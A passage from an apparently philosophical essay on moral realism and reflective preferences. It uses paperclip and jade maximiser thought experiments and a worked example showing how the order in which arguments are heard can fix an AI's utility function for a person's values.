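Moral realists hold that some things are good whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, we have a reason to prefer whichever procedure is better at finding the truth. We trust someone to tell the time if their answers match the actual time, whether or not they would endorse their own method. If considering the arguments in two different orders led Nadia to opposite conclusions about the same moral question, at least one conclusion would be wrong.

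Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, disputes a view of this kind, James Griffin's claim that it is reasonable to desire only what is valuable or good. On Griffin's view, Nadia's informed desires would matter because they respond to what is good, not because they are hers.

Moral realism would end the regress in principle, but people would still have to find the right procedure. They could check moral conclusions only by more moral reflection, and many procedures could agree and all be wrong. Realism also doesn't guarantee that the moral truth will motivate anyone, and the paperclip agent wouldn't be motivated by it.

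### Agents whose values are already settled

Most of these objections don't affect a strict maximiser that has a complete utility function and applies it correctly. Reflection leaves such an agent's weights unchanged, so its rule is T(w) = w. Every weight is then a fixed point, so a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could both reflect forever without their values becoming more similar.

A better-informed version of the paperclip agent would have the same utility function, so it would share the agent's concerns and wouldn't need to live every life to compare them. Vivid descriptions wouldn't change what it wanted. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a robot with a "utility function slot". We could read the robot's values there without asking what it would want under ideal conditions. The robot doesn't have to choose a reflection procedure, so neither the circle nor the regress arises.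 It also has no reason to ask why it should follow its reflected values, because they are the ones it already acts on.

A utility-maximising agent can still be wrong about facts, and damage to its program could still change its goal, but these are problems of accuracy and engineering. The philosophical objections apply again if its utility function becomes ambiguous, as when the jade agent learned that jade was two minerals. That agent has to choose how to extend its values and needs some standard for doing so.

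They also return when the agent's goal refers to a person. Suppose designers build an AI to maximise what Nadia would value after hearing the argument for strangers and the argument for her family once each. If they specify that she hears the argument for strangers first, her weight on strangers will be 0.375, and the AI will prefer a gift worth 10 to her family to one worth 10 to strangers, by 6.25 to 3.75. If they specify the other order, its preference will be reversed by the same margin. Either way, the AI has a definite utility function and no reason to doubt it. But if the designers leave the order out, the AI's goal doesn't determine which gift is better, and somebody has to decide that on other grounds.
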